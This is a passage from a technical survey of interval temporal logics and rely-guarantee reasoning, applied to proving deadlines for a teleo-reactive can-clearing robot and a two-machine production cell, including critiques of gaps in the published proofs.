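Hansen and Zhou's induction rule is such a proof method. To prove that a property holds on every interval, one shows that it holds at single moments and still holds after adding a phase in which the state S is constantly on or off. With this rule they prove that every interval of positive length ends in a stretch throughout which S is on or off. This is false on [0, 1] for a state that switches at 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, because every stretch ending at 1 contains further switches. The rule would therefore prove a false statement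 if the logic allowed such states. Hansen and Zhou exclude them by requiring that every state change only finitely often in any bounded interval.

Dongol and colleagues make the exclusion an explicit condition instead. A state predicate is non-Zeno on an interval if the interval divides into finitely many pieces on which the predicate is alternately true throughout and false throughout. In the robot's case, a predicate such as "a can lies ahead" depends on the people at the table, so the condition becomes part of what the program assumes about them. Dongol and colleagues add that a specification may safely permit Zeno behaviour, because no real system will exhibit it, but nobody can build a system whose specification requires it.

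### What happens at a single moment

The Duration Calculus ignores single moments by design. In one of Hansen and Zhou's examples, gas flows at second 2 and afterwards, but the flame burns only after second 2, so gas leaks at exactly one moment. The integral of the leak is zero, and no formula of the calculus can distinguish this burner from one that never leaks.

Dongol and colleagues wanted to combine their logic with time bands, which are levels of time granularity. A moment in one band can be a whole interval in a finer one. A leak that lasts one moment on a scale of seconds might last ten milliseconds on a finer scale, so they could not discard it. In their logic, "throughout" therefore means at every moment without exception.

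This stricter meaning would bring back the problem of the shared moment at a cut, so their intervals may include or exclude either endpoint, and adjoining intervals share no moment. One can cut [0, 5] at second 2 into [0, 2) and [2, 5], where the round bracket excludes second 2, or into [0, 2] and (2, 5]. A signal can then be 0 throughout the first part and 1 throughout the second.

Intervals that exclude an endpoint require extra work at the boundaries. Suppose a quantity v rises steadily and reaches 11 at second 1. On the interval (1, 2], v gets arbitrarily close to 11 but never equals it. Dongol and colleagues therefore distinguish the limit of v at the start of an interval, which is 11 here, from the truth of "v = 11" at the start, which is false. Because chop only describes what happens inside an interval, they also need operators for the intervals just before and just after the current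 one, for example to state that the robot achieves its goal immediately after an interval ends. Hansen and Zhou note that chop alone can express only safety properties, and they list several extensions for expressing progress without a deadline.

### What a computer can decide

Hansen and Zhou describe an algorithm that determines whether certain formulas of these logics are always true. These formulas combine "S throughout" with chop, "not" and "or", and contain no lengths. In discrete time, where intervals start and end at whole numbers and states change only there, the algorithm translates a formula into a regular language, which is a set of strings that a finite automaton can recognise. Each letter lists the conditions that hold during one unit of time. A formula is satisfiable exactly when its language contains at least one string, which is easy to check. A modified translation works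 for continuous time.

In the worst case, each "not" in a formula can add another exponential to the running time. Halpern and colleagues report a similar result for interval temporal logic. Its propositional version is undecidable in general. It becomes decidable if the truth of each basic statement depends only on the first state of the interval, but even then no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds the running time. However, formulas from practice rarely nest negations deeply. In the 1990s, an implementation by Skakkebæk and Sestoft took about twelve minutes to verify a formula of 3,775 characters while proving a mutual exclusion protocol correct.

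In continuous time, the problem becomes undecidable if formulas can also state that an interval has exactly length k, for some fixed positive k. The proof uses formulas to describe runs of a simple computer with two counters, for which no algorithm can decide whether a program halts. The formulas represent a counter's value as the number of times a condition switches on within a stretch of length k, which can be any number because time is dense. The problem remains undecidable if the only length constraint allowed is the deadline "shorter than k", because an interval has length k exactly when it is not shorter than k but all its proper subintervals are.

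In discrete time, the logic remains decidable with exact whole-number lengths, and the algorithm can prove that the 1993 gas burner design meets its requirements. This result doesn't carry over to continuous time. For example, the statement "Every interval of positive length can be cut into two intervals of positive length" is true in continuous time but false in discrete time, where an interval of length 1 has no interior point.

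People therefore write most proofs involving real deadlines by hand and check them by computer. Skakkebæk and Shankar extended PVS, a proof assistant that checks each step of a proof, to handle the Duration Calculus. Researchers who used it to recheck published case studies found errors in the original proofs.

Timed automata allow more automation in continuous time. A timed automaton is a finite state machine with clocks that all run at the same rate. A transition can test a clock against a constant and reset it to zero. The burner's design needs two states and one clock, which the automaton resets at every change. The automaton must leave the leaking state before the clock passes 1, and may return only when the clock shows at least 30. A model checker can explore this automaton completely, because it can group the infinitely many clock readings into finitely many classes. The requirement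 of one twentieth is harder to express, since it depends on the total time over many leaks and an ordinary clock can't pause between them. With clocks that can pause, it is undecidable in general whether the automaton can reach a given state. Hansen and Zhou mention algorithms that use linear and integer programming to check a restricted class of automata against a linear inequality between durations, which is the form of the burner's requirement.

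### Rely and guarantee inside an interval logic

In *RGITL*, Schellhorn, Tofan and colleagues (2014) combined interval temporal logic with rely and guarantee conditions and built the result into KIV, an interactive theorem prover. In their intervals, program steps alternate with environment steps, so formulas use x for a variable's value at the start, x' for its value after the program's step, and x'' for its value after the environment's step that follows. A guarantee condition relates x to x', and a rely condition relates x' to x''. For the processes that remove numbers from a shared set w, "the environment adds nothing" becomes w'' ⊆ w'.

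Programs are formulas in this logic, and its rule for running two of them in parallel allows their properties to take any form. Suppose every run of the first program has property P1 and every run of the second has property P2. If every interleaving of a run that has P1 with a run that has P2 has property P, then the two programs running in parallel have P. Schellhorn and colleagues derive the parallel rule for rely and guarantee conditions from this as a theorem. They also derive a rule for lock-freedom, the progress property that some process always eventually completes its operation, however the scheduler treats the others. P1 can also describe the order of events, such as the order of marking and deleting on which Ben-Ari's garbage collector depends.

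An interval's length in this logic is its number of steps, so a deadline in seconds would again need a clock variable. Its developers used the logic for algorithms in which several processes share a data structure without locks, including a queue and a stack that reclaims its own memory. They found that the main difficulty in such proofs is still finding suitable invariants and rely conditions. They first checked the logic's basic rules only on paper. Formalising its semantics in KIV and proving almost all the rules there took several person-months and led to some minor corrections.

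## Proving a robot controller whose actions take time (1994–2014)

The can-clearing robot runs a teleo-reactive program, which is an ordered list of actions that take time, each with a guard condition. The robot runs the first action whose guard holds. Nilsson's *Teleo-Reactive Programs for Agent Control* proposed such programs for mobile robots in 1994. In 2014, Dongol and colleagues published a method for proving that such a program reaches its goal by a deadline.

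### Nilsson's ordered lists

In a conventional program, a routine that calls another has to wait until the called routine returns. This is awkward for a robot, because the called routine may run into a situation that its programmer did not foresee. Nilsson wanted robots to respond continuously to their surroundings, as an analog control circuit does. A robot with a teleo-reactive program therefore evaluates all its guards all the time. The following program, slightly reworded, drives a robot to a given place:

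```
at the place      ->  nil
facing the place  ->  move
true              ->  rotate
```

The action *nil* does nothing. The action *move* has no built-in end, so the robot drives ahead until a different guard becomes the first true one. If somebody turns the robot away from the place, it rotates until it faces the place again and drives on, and if somebody carries it there, it stops at once.

A programmer writes such a list backwards from the goal, which is the first guard. The second guard is the weakest condition from which the second action will eventually achieve the goal, and every later action must likewise achieve some guard above its own. Nilsson calls this the regression property. A list is "universal" if it has this property and, in every situation, at least one of its guards is true. He wrote that it is "easy to see" that a universal list always reaches its goal if there are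 no sensing or execution errors.

When errors do occur, Nilsson's claim is looser. Setbacks do no more than delay the robot, provided its actions "usually" have their normal effects, and in a footnote he chose not to define that word more precisely. In his experiments, a real robot still followed walls and corridors despite occasional extreme errors in its range readings and deliberate attempts to confuse it. But this robustness made the programs harder to debug, because a program with mistakes often worked rather well, and the mistakes caused problems only when a larger program used it. Nilsson left open in what sense anyone could prove these programs correct. He expected a proof to need assumptions about the environment, since some environments might be too hostile for any robot to reach its goal.

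### The can-clearing program

Dongol and colleagues give the robot four short lists. In plain words, they are:

```
robot:
  can in depot, and (not at depot or grippers open)  ->  nil
  can in depot                                       ->  ungrasp
  holding a can                                      ->  go_depot
  true                                               ->  collect

go_depot:
  depot ahead      ->  forward
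  true             ->  rotate

collect:
  can ahead        ->  fetch
  true             ->  rotate

fetch:
  touching a can   ->  grasp
  grippers open    ->  forward
  true             ->  ungrasp
```

"Open" means fully open, and "touching a can" means that the can is both ahead of the robot and in contact with it.

Each guard implicitly includes the negation of all guards above it. The second line of *robot* has the guard "can in depot", but it runs only when the first line doesn't, so the robot is at the depot and its grippers are not fully open. This happens when the robot has just delivered a can and still has to let go of it.

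Guards also apply inside nested lists. The robot runs *fetch* only while the depot is empty, it holds nothing and a can is ahead, although none of these conditions appear in *fetch*. If a bystander puts a can in the depot while the robot is closing its grippers on another, the first guard of *robot* becomes true and the robot stops immediately.

Dongol and colleagues compare this program with the equivalent flat loop, which assigns new speeds at every step. Every condition in the loop has to be explicit (the action names below stand for the speed assignments):

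```
can in depot, and (not at depot or open)           ->  nil
can in depot, at depot, not open                   ->  ungrasp
depot empty, holding, depot ahead                  ->  forward
depot empty, holding, depot not ahead              ->  rotate
depot empty, not holding, touching a can           ->  grasp
depot empty, can ahead, not touching, open         ->  forward
depot empty, can ahead, not touching, not open     ->  ungrasp
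depot empty, no can ahead                          ->  rotate
```

The order of the lines no longer matters, because only one guard can be true at a time. But it is now hard to see why the robot does each thing, and the program is harder to change. To make the robot recharge when its battery is low, a programmer can add one line at the top of the nested program, but has to add "battery not low" to all eight guards in the flat one.

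The flat version makes it easy to check the owner's safety demand, that the robot never open its grippers while holding a can, except at the depot. Dongol and colleagues prove only progress for this robot, but the safety property follows from the guards. Only two of the eight lines open the grippers. One runs only at the depot, and the other runs only when the robot is not touching a can, so it cannot be holding one. This argument assumes that the sensors are right but nothing about the people at the table, while proving progress requires assuming much more.

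### What a program means over an interval

Each action is an interval predicate about rates of change. *Rotate* turns the robot at a constant rate κ, *forward* moves it at speed ξ, and *grasp* and *ungrasp* close and open the grippers at speed φ until they reach the end of their range. Nothing else about the robot changes.

The meaning of a whole list is also an interval predicate, which Dongol and colleagues define recursively. Take a list T whose first line is c → M, followed by the remaining lines S. T describes the robot's behaviour on an interval if one of two things is true:

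- c holds throughout and the robot behaves as M describes, either for the whole interval or up to a cut, after which c is false and T describes the rest
- c is false throughout and the robot behaves as S describes, either for the whole interval or up to a cut, after which c is true and T describes the rest

For the list *collect*, this means that a run alternates between stretches of *fetch*, with a can ahead, and *rotate*, with none ahead. If M is itself a list, the same definition applies to it. An empty list permits any behaviour, so a robot might do anything when no guard is true. The programs avoid this by ending every list with the guard "true". The definition also permits any behaviour if a guard switches infinitely often within the interval (Zeno behaviour).

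A specification has the form {r} P {q}, where P is a program and the rely condition r and the guarantee q are interval predicates. It means that for every interval and every possible behaviour of the robot and its surroundings, if r holds and the robot behaves as P describes, then q holds. Jones needed four predicates because his conditions described single states or single steps. An interval predicate can describe the start, the end and everything in between, so two are enough.

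The rely condition may not mention the program's outputs, because otherwise some triples would be vacuously true. *Nil* keeps the robot's speed at zero, so if a rely condition could require a speed of 0.2 metres per second, no behaviour would satisfy both. Since a contradiction implies anything, one could prove from these conditions that *Nil* delivers a can, even though the robot never moves.

The can-clearing robot's outputs are the rates of change of its angle, its position and the gap between its grippers. Taken literally, the rule does not cover the angle, position and gap themselves. All three appear in the robot's rely condition because the sensor definitions use them. A careless author could therefore still restrict the robot's own movement in a rely condition, so someone has to read the condition as well as check its list of variables.

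### The progression theorem

Let g be the goal, and let ℓ be the length of the interval. The property to prove has the form

{r and ℓ ≥ L} T {g is false throughout ⇒ g is true immediately afterwards}

Under the rely condition, this triple sets a deadline, because the robot can't go for longer than L without reaching its goal. If g were false throughout an interval longer than L, the triple would apply to the first L seconds of that interval. Then g would have to be true immediately after those L seconds, which contradicts its being false throughout the interval.

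The progression theorem derives such a triple for a list T, again consisting of c → M and the remaining lines S, from three triples about its parts:

1. {r and ℓ ≥ L1} S {c and g are both false throughout ⇒ c or g is true immediately afterwards}
2. {r and ℓ ≥ L2} M {c is true and g false throughout ⇒ g is true immediately afterwards}
3. {r} M {c is true and g false throughout ⇒ c or g is true immediately afterwards}

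If all three premises hold, T reaches g within L1 + L2. For *collect*, whose goal is to hold a can, the premises are that rotating brings a can into view within L1, that *fetch* gets hold of it within L2, and that the robot does not lose sight of the can while *fetch* runs. The theorem also requires r to split, meaning that if r holds on an interval, it holds on every part of that interval, and to rule out Zeno behaviour of c. The full version adds two predicates, one for the guards of the surrounding lists and one for a condition at the start, such as a can being on the table.

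The proof concerns an interval of length at least L1 + L2 during which the robot never holds a can. In the first case, a can is ahead at the start. If it stays ahead throughout, the robot runs *fetch* for the whole interval, and by premise 2 it holds the can immediately afterwards. Otherwise, the interval is split at the point where the robot loses sight of the can. By premise 3, just after the split either a can is ahead or the robot is holding one. This is a contradiction, because no can is ahead at that point and the robot holds nothing during the interval.

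Now suppose no can is ahead at the start. The robot rotates, and by premise 1 a can comes into view within L1. At least L2 of the interval remains, and this remainder starts with a can ahead, so the argument above applies to it. This step uses the rely condition on the later part of the interval, which is why r has to split.

Premise 3 is needed because premise 2 says that *fetch* succeeds only over intervals in which the guard remains true. Suppose a programmer changed the second line of *fetch* so that the robot drives forward only if its grippers are open and the can is at least 30 centimetres away. The robot would approach to 30 centimetres, the guard would become false, and the robot would fall through to *ungrasp*. Since its grippers are already open, it would stand there indefinitely. Nilsson warned of this kind of mistake, in which an action falsifies its own guard before it has achieved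 anything. The word "weakest" in his definition rules out such guards. The progression theorem instead states the requirement, with times added, as a separate triple that somebody can check.

Researchers have since proved similar theorems for behaviour trees, which also arrange a robot's actions by priority, but in a tree. *Behavior Trees in Robot Control Systems* (2022) divides the robot's possible states into regions, one for each action, and shows that the robot succeeds if it never stays in a region forever and each region leads only to success or to regions later in a given order. *Continuous-Time Behavior Trees as Discontinuous Dynamical Systems* (2021) derives a bound on the total time from a time limit for each region, provided that the robot stays within permitted states. The time limits correspond to premise 2 and the permitted states to premise 3. These theorems describe how the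 state changes with an equation that depends only on the state and the controller, so the equation would have to include people who push cans about. *Progress Constraints for Reinforcement Learning in Behavior Trees* (2026) uses a theorem of this kind to restrict controllers that learn by trial and error.

### Seven things to achieve and six to keep

The robot's goal, which is the first guard of *robot*, is that a can is in the depot and the robot is not standing there with its grippers still partly closed. Dongol and colleagues apply the progression theorem repeatedly until only single actions are left. *Nil* needs no proof, because its guard is the goal. Each of the other seven actions in the flat list must achieve something within a time limit. Six of them must also preserve something, but the rotation in search of a can has nothing to preserve because its guard is "true".

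| Action | Situation | Has to achieve | Must not lose meanwhile | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rotate | no can ahead | a can ahead | – | full turn / κ |
| ungrasp | can ahead, not touching it, grippers not open | grippers open, can ahead | can ahead | gripper range / φ |
| forward | can ahead, grippers open | touching the can | can ahead, grippers open | longest distance / ξ |
| grasp | touching the can | holding it | contact with the can | gripper range / φ |
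| rotate | holding a can, depot not ahead | depot ahead, still holding | the can | full turn / κ |
| forward | holding a can, depot ahead | can in depot | the can, depot ahead | longest distance / ξ |
| ungrasp | at depot, can in it, grippers not open | grippers open, can still in depot | can in depot | gripper range / φ |

In every row except the last, the robot also meets the requirement if a can reaches the depot some other way. "Longest distance" is the greatest distance between any two points on the robot's table. The bound for the whole delivery is the sum of the seven limits.

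Each obligation mentions only one action and the rely condition. If new wheels change how the robot drives forward, four of the thirteen proofs have to be redone, two for achieving and two for preserving. Dongol and colleagues point out that the nested program has the same obligations as the flat one. Nesting makes the program easier to read and change, but it does not reduce the number of obligations about single actions.

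### Finding the rely condition

The obligations are first written with r unspecified. Dongol and colleagues work out r by attempting each proof and adding whatever is missing. In the first row of the table, for example, the robot will see a can during a full turn if one stays where it is. Their first candidate for r is that, in every interval, at least one can on the table does not move. This is too strong, because it fails whenever the table is empty. They weaken it to apply only if there is a can on the table at the start of the interval. It is still too strong, because if only one can is left, the robot itself has to move it. The final version therefore applies only to intervals during which the robot sees no can.

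The complete rely condition has five parts:

- The sensors are always right and have no delay.
- If there is a can on the table at the start of an interval, and the robot sees none during it, then at least one can stays still throughout.
- A can that the robot sees but does not hold stays still.
- The depot does not move.
- A can that the robot holds stays in its grasp, and a can that the robot has brought to the depot stays there while the grippers open.

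They also rule out Zeno behaviour of the guards. All five parts split, as the theorem requires.

The rely condition covers more than the behaviour of people. It also includes the assumption that a held can moves with the robot, because the definition of *forward* describes how the robot moves but not what happens to a can in its grippers. A proof about the controller therefore treats the friction between the gripper and the can as part of the environment.

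### A deadline in seconds

Dongol and colleagues leave the speeds as symbols. Suppose that the robot turns at π/5 radians per second, so that a full turn takes 10 seconds. Suppose also that it drives at 0.2 metres per second on a table whose longest distance is 2 metres, which takes another 10 seconds, and that its grippers have a range of 0.1 metres and move at 0.05 metres per second, which takes 2 seconds. In the order of the table, the limits add up to

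10 + 2 + 10 + 2 + 10 + 10 + 2 = 46 seconds.

The robot can therefore meet a sixty-second delivery deadline, provided that there is a can on the table at the start and the rely condition holds. Turning and driving take 40 of the 46 seconds. Doubling the robot's turning speed would save 10 seconds, whereas doubling the speed of its grippers would save only 3.

The sum is a few seconds too high, because the worst cases of the seven actions can't all occur in one run. For example, if a robot on a round table 2 metres across drives the full 2 metres to a can, and the depot is then also 2 metres away, the depot must be directly behind it. The robot then needs only half a turn, which takes 5 seconds rather than 10. The proof can't use the shorter time because each action is proved separately, so the limit for each rotation has to hold wherever the other actions have left the robot.

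The triple holds for every interval, so the deadline can also be counted from moments after somebody switches the robot on. Suppose a bystander snatches a can out of the grippers after half a minute. The rely condition is then false for any interval that contains the theft, and the robot may miss its original deadline. But if people then respect the rely condition and there is a can on the table, a new 46-second period begins at once. This works because the predicates for the robot's actions all split, so a description of the whole run is also true of its later part.

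### What remains to be done by hand

Applying the theorem repeatedly is mechanical, and Dongol and colleagues wrote a program to do it in Prolog, a language designed for matching logical patterns. The user supplies the robot program, the starting condition and the goal. The tool returns the obligations for the individual actions and the sum of their time limits. It also simplifies the formulas, using facts such as "a robot touching a can must have a can ahead". Writing these formulas by hand would be error-prone, because each one accumulates conditions from several levels of the program.

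The tool doesn't prove the obligations or find the rely condition. People do both on paper, and two details of the published proof show why a computer check would be useful. For the action that opens the grippers, Dongol and colleagues give the time limit as the present gap between the grippers divided by their speed, which is the time needed to close them completely. If the grippers start closed, the gap is zero, so this limit allows no time to open them. Dividing the full range of the grippers by their speed, as in the table, gives a safe limit for both directions.

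The other gap concerns the drive to the depot, where the proof uses the claim that there is a can in the depot whenever a robot holding a can is at the depot. This doesn't follow from the paper's definitions, because the robot is at the depot when it is close enough to touch the depot, but a can is in the depot only if its position exactly equals the depot's. Both gaps are easy to repair, and neither affects the theorem.

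In *Automatic Verification of Teleo-reactive Programs Using a Model Checker*, Sato calls this method "partially mechanised" and tries to automate the whole task. Sato's programs are written in TeleoR, which Clark and Robinson describe in *Concurrent Task Programming of Robotic Agents in TeleoR* as a major extension of Nilsson's language. A compiler translates each program into a finite model, which the model checker MCMAS explores. The user has to write assumptions about the environment in a separate file, because an unrestricted environment could always carry the robot back to where it started.

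Here too, automating the proof requires limits on the programs. TeleoR can simulate any computer, so no algorithm can verify all of its programs, and Sato has to restrict the language to variables with finitely many values. Sato also excludes every rule that refers to time, because counting clock ticks would multiply the number of states. Within these limits, the model checker can confirm that the robot eventually reaches its goal, but it can't give a deadline. The method of Dongol and colleagues gives the deadline, but people have to prove each obligation themselves.

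### Perfect sensors and patient people

The proof relies on idealised sensors. By definition, the robot sees a can only when it faces exactly in the can's direction. A rotating robot does so for a single instant, and the proof assumes that it stops rotating at that instant. At π/5 radians (36 degrees) per second, a delay of a twentieth of a second would turn the robot 1.8 degrees too far. It would then no longer see the can, so its program would make it rotate again, and it would make another full turn with the same result. With this delay, the robot might never deliver a can, let alone within 46 seconds.

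In practice, a sensor responds to any part of a can. A can 6 centimetres wide at a distance of 1 metre covers about 3.4 degrees, so the robot would still see it after turning 1.8 degrees too far. But the robot would no longer point at the centre of the can, so the proofs for *forward* and *grasp* would need tolerances they currently lack. Nilsson dealt with this informally, by assuming that his robots' guards had enough built-in slack to keep the robots from oscillating.

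The conditions on people are also strict. Nobody may take the can that the robot is heading for, even when the robot is still across the table. Nobody may push it towards the grippers, even to help, because a can that the robot sees has to stay still. People may add cans, move cans that the robot doesn't see as long as at least one stays in place, or put a can in the depot themselves. These conditions might suit a fenced-off workstation. At a table where people regularly reach for the cans, 46 uninterrupted seconds may be rare, and the proof gives no deadline without them.

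Dongol and colleagues acknowledge most of these idealisations. They reply that the example is meant to show that their logic can verify goal-directed programs, and that they could have made it more complicated. An action can be defined by any prefix-closed predicate, so its definition can include, for instance, delays and acceleration. *Reasoning About Teleo-Reactive Programs Under Parallel Composition* (Dongol and Hayes, 2011) had already shown that the logic extends to controllers that run in parallel, though again with perfectly sampled sensors.

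This is a fair defence of the logic, but it doesn't fully cover the progression theorem. The theorem's proof cuts a run at the exact moment a guard changes and assumes the program changes its action at that moment. A real controller reads its sensors at intervals and reacts a little later. By 2014, Dongol and colleagues had a separate semantics for such controllers, but no progression theorem for it. They reported that early attempts to find one were "non-trivial" because the state a controller observes can differ from the actual one.

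## Controllers that run in parallel (2011–2014)

The can-clearing robot runs a single program, which performs one action at a time. A factory cell usually has several controllers that run at once and can interfere with each other. In their 2011 report, Dongol and Hayes extended their interval logic to such controllers and proved a small production cell correct. Some of their proofs have gaps, mostly where two modules depend on each other.

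### One interval, separate outputs

Jones's method treats parallel processes as taking turns, but two motors can run at the same time. Dongol and Hayes therefore use true concurrency, in which both programs act throughout the same interval. Each program's behaviour is an interval predicate, so the behaviour of the pair is the conjunction of the two predicates, with no interleavings to consider.

The two descriptions in a conjunction can contradict each other if both programs set the same variable. Suppose a hose adds 3 litres of water per second to a tank while a pump removes 2. If the hose's description sets the rate of change of the volume to 3 and the pump's sets it to −2, no behaviour satisfies both, so one can prove anything about the pair. Dongol and Hayes therefore forbid parallel programs to share an output. For the tank, they introduce an inflow that only the hose sets and an outflow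 that only the pump sets, and define the rate of change as inflow minus outflow. The volume then rises by 1 litre per second. Proving a claim about the volume now requires a guarantee from each program. If the hose adds at most 3 litres per second and the pump removes at least 2, a tank with 60 litres of free space cannot overflow for at least a minute.

The definition also has to specify which outputs each program does not control. An action in this logic keeps constant every output that it does not set so, for example, the grippers stay still while the robot turns. If this rule applied to the whole system, the hose's program would hold the outflow constant. Each program's description therefore omits the other program's outputs.

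### A rule that runs one way

The parallel rule has two premises, each a triple of rely condition, program and guarantee:

- {r1} M1 {g1}
- {r2 and g1} M2 {g2}

These premises imply {r1 and r2} M1 ∥ M2 {g1 and g2}. On any interval where r1 and r2 hold and both programs run, g1 holds by the first premise. Since r2 and g1 both hold on that interval, g2 holds by the second premise.

The proof is this short because M2 may rely on M1, but M1 may not rely on M2. The conditions r1 and r2 may not refer to either program's outputs, so M1 has to establish g1 on its own. Jones's parallel rule lets each process rely on the other, so it needs an argument about which could fail first.

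Dongol and Hayes also give a version in which the second premise is {r2} M2 {g1 ⇒ g2}. In this version, g1 can mention M2's outputs, which a rely condition for M2 could not do. If neither program uses the other's outputs, they call the arrangement simple parallelism, and each program can be proved separately.

In a pipeline, M1 and M2 run in parallel and M1's outputs are hidden from everything outside the pair. For example, a perception module might report the distance to a can only to a drive module. Hiding a variable weakens a guarantee g to "g holds for some value of the hidden variable". If the perception module guarantees a reported distance within 2 centimetres of the true one, hiding the report leaves only the claim that some number lies within 2 centimetres of the true distance, which is always true. The pipeline rule therefore uses the perception module's guarantee, g1, to prove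 the drive module's guarantee before hiding the report. The final guarantee is not allowed to mention the hidden variable, so hiding the variable doesn't change it.

### A table and a robot arm

The production cell is a standard case study, which Dongol and Hayes reduce to two machines. A table receives metal disks from a feed belt and lowers them to the level of a robot arm. The arm picks up each disk and takes it to a depot. In plain words, the programs are:

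```
table:
  gripper not near table                       ->  run_table
  true                                         ->  nil

run_table:
  disk on table, table not at robot's level    ->  lower
  no disk on table, table not at belt's level  ->  raise
  true                                         ->  nil

robot:
  holding a disk                               ->  deliver
  disk on table, table at robot's level        ->  pick_up
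  true                                         ->  turn to middle

deliver:
  gripper at depot                             ->  ungrip
  true                                         ->  turn to depot

pick_up:
  gripper at table, gripper open               ->  grip
  gripper open                                 ->  turn to table
  true                                         ->  ungrip
```

The safety property is that the table is at the robot's level whenever the gripper is "near" it, meaning that the arm is in the region where it could hit the table. More exactly, if this is true just before an interval, it remains true throughout the interval.

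The rule for simple parallelism would require one guarantee about the table alone and another about the robot alone that together imply the property. The obvious candidates fail because the table has to move up and down and the gripper has to approach it. The property requires that these movements never happen at the wrong time, which depends on outputs of both programs.

Dongol and Hayes get round this by looking only at stretches of time in which the property is violated throughout, so that the gripper is near and the table is at the wrong level. Most of both programs is then switched off. The table runs *nil*, because the gripper is near. The robot can't run *pick_up*, because the table is not at its level, so it is either delivering a disk or turning to the middle. Suppose the property held just before such a stretch began. There are two ways in which it could have held:

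- The table was at the robot's level. Then it still is, because *nil* does not change its height.
- The gripper was not near the table. Then it still isn't, because *ungrip* runs only at the depot here, and the two turns lead away from the table.

Both contradict the assumption that the property is violated, so no violation can begin. In terms of the rules, the table guarantees that its height doesn't change, and the robot guarantees that the property is preserved if the height doesn't change. The second version of the parallel rule combines these two guarantees.

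This proof assumes nothing about the disks, which people may add or remove at any time. It does assume that the arm never starts on the far side of the table, where turning to the middle would sweep it across the table. It also assumes that the robot reacts instantly. If someone takes the disk away just before the gripper reaches the region near the table, an ideal robot turns back at once, but a real one that reacts a tenth of a second late may enter the region after the table has started to rise.

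The cell also doesn't quite fit the definitions. Dongol and Hayes build it with simple parallelism, even though the table's guard depends on the gripper's position and the robot's guards depend on the table's height. Even their one-way rule, as they justify it, forbids the first program from reading the second's outputs. The safety proof still holds because the rule's logic uses only the two triples and the conjunction of the two behaviours, so a program may read anything as long as its guarantee does not depend on what it reads.

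### A chain of time limits

The progress property is that any disk on the table eventually reaches the depot. Dongol and Hayes divide this into two parts, from the table to the gripper and from the gripper to the depot. They work out the first part, which involves both machines. The rely condition is that a disk on the table stays there as long as the robot does not hold it.

Their transitivity lemma joins stages. If the system reaches condition c within L1, and from c it reaches the goal within L2, then it reaches the goal within L1 + L2. As in the progression theorem, the rely condition must split. Applying the lemma twice gives three stages:

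| Stage | Situation at the start | What has to happen | Example limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disk on the table | table reaches the robot's level | 4 s |
| 2 | table at the robot's level, robot perhaps holding an earlier disk | robot lets go of the earlier disk | 3 s |
| 3 | table at the robot's level, robot holding nothing | robot holds the disk | 5 s |

The limits are symbols in the report. The example values assume that the table descends 40 centimetres at 10 centimetres per second, the arm takes 3 seconds to turn between the table and the depot, and the gripper opens or closes in 1 second.

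Stage 1 uses the safety property. The table would stop if the gripper came near it, but the gripper can't be near while the table is at the wrong level, so the table descends without interruption. In stage 2, the table waits at the robot's level, because its program keeps it there as long as it holds a disk. This holds whatever the robot does, so the proof for the robot can assume it. Stage 3 therefore involves only the robot, with a disk waiting at the right height, so the methods for a single controller apply.

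The limits add up to 12 seconds, but 9 would be enough. The arm can deliver the earlier disk while the table is still descending, so the first two stages together take 4 seconds rather than 7. The lemma adds the limits as if the stages happened one after the other, so its total doesn't account for all the time saved by running the machines in parallel.

Dongol and Hayes omit the proof of stage 3, calling it straightforward, but it would fail for the program as printed. They define "gripper open" as fully open, and *grip* runs only while the gripper is open. As soon as the fingers begin to close, that guard becomes false and the last line of *pick_up* opens them again, so the robot never holds a disk. This is the mistake Nilsson warned about. Checking the third premise of the progression theorem that Dongol and colleagues published three years later would reveal it, because *grip* does not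 preserve its own guard. The program is easy to fix because the report's own description of it gives the right guard, that the fingers are further apart than the width of a disk.

### An inverter connected to itself

A module can also receive its own output as input. Dongol and Hayes define this feedback by taking the module's description and writing the output wherever the input appears. Their rule for a module M has two premises:

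- {r} M {g}
- {r1} M with feedback {r, with the output in place of the input}

The conclusion is {r1} M with feedback {g, with the same replacement}. That is, if the loop itself supplies what M relies on, M's guarantee holds in the loop.

Dongol and Hayes give the example of an oscillator made from an inverter. The inverter's output is false until time ε, and after that it is always the opposite of the input ε earlier. Let r be the condition that the input alternates, being false for a time ε, then true for ε, and so on. If r holds, the output alternates in the same way. For instance, an input that is false from 0 to ε makes the output true from ε to 2ε. They then connect the output to the input and conclude, without any assumption, that the oscillator's output alternates.

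The conclusion is right, but their premises do not establish it. With no assumption, r1 is "true", so the second premise becomes the claim they want to prove, that the oscillator's output alternates. In place of that premise, they use a property they call trivial, that the oscillator's output alternates if its input does. But once the wire is connected, the input counts as one of the oscillator's own outputs, which a rely condition may not mention.

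An induction over time completes the proof. From 0 to ε, the output is false by definition. If it is constant during one period of length ε, it has the opposite constant value during the next, because each moment's output is the opposite of the output ε earlier. So the output alternates from one period to the next. The proof works because the output at any moment depends only on earlier outputs. If ε were zero, the output would have to be the opposite of itself, and no behaviour would satisfy the description. The proof would also fail if the delay halved each time, from half a second to a quarter to an eighth, because the induction would never get past the first second.

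The definitions also need two small corrections. First, time has to start at 0. The report defines time over all real numbers and defines the output as false at every time before ε. The output is then false at −ε, so it must be true at 0, but it must also be false there because 0 is before ε. Second, the claim holds only for intervals that start at 0, 2ε, 4ε and so on, and last a whole number of delays. An interval that starts at ε, for example, begins with the output true.

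For a modular proof, the inverter's contract could guarantee that if the input alternates correctly up to some time t, the output does so up to t + ε. This is the real-time counterpart of Abadi and Lamport's requirement that a guarantee outlast its assumption by one step. A framework by Furia and colleagues also requires a guarantee to continue past the interval of the rely condition. Dongol and Hayes present this as a drawback, but their own oscillator needs such a guarantee.

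Later work on control systems makes the same distinction. In *Contract-Based Design for Hybrid Dynamical Systems and Invariance Properties*, Belamfedel Alaoui and Saoud (2024) call a contract weakly satisfied if, whenever the assumption has held up to some time, the guarantee has held up to that time too. They prove that weak satisfaction is enough when one system's output is the next system's input, but that a system whose output is its own input must satisfy its contract in a stronger sense. For example, a module that copies its input without delay weakly satisfies the contract "if the input is 0, the output is 0". But if its output is connected to its input, the signal can either stay at 0 or rise steadily from 0, since the module would copy both. *Compositional Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Tasks via Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2022) uses an induction like the one for the oscillator,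 which proves the guarantees for each time step of length δ from those for the previous step.

Dongol and Hayes hoped to avoid such loops by using time bands, so that no program would change its own input within one band. They published a method for this in 2012.

### Timed automata with related clocks

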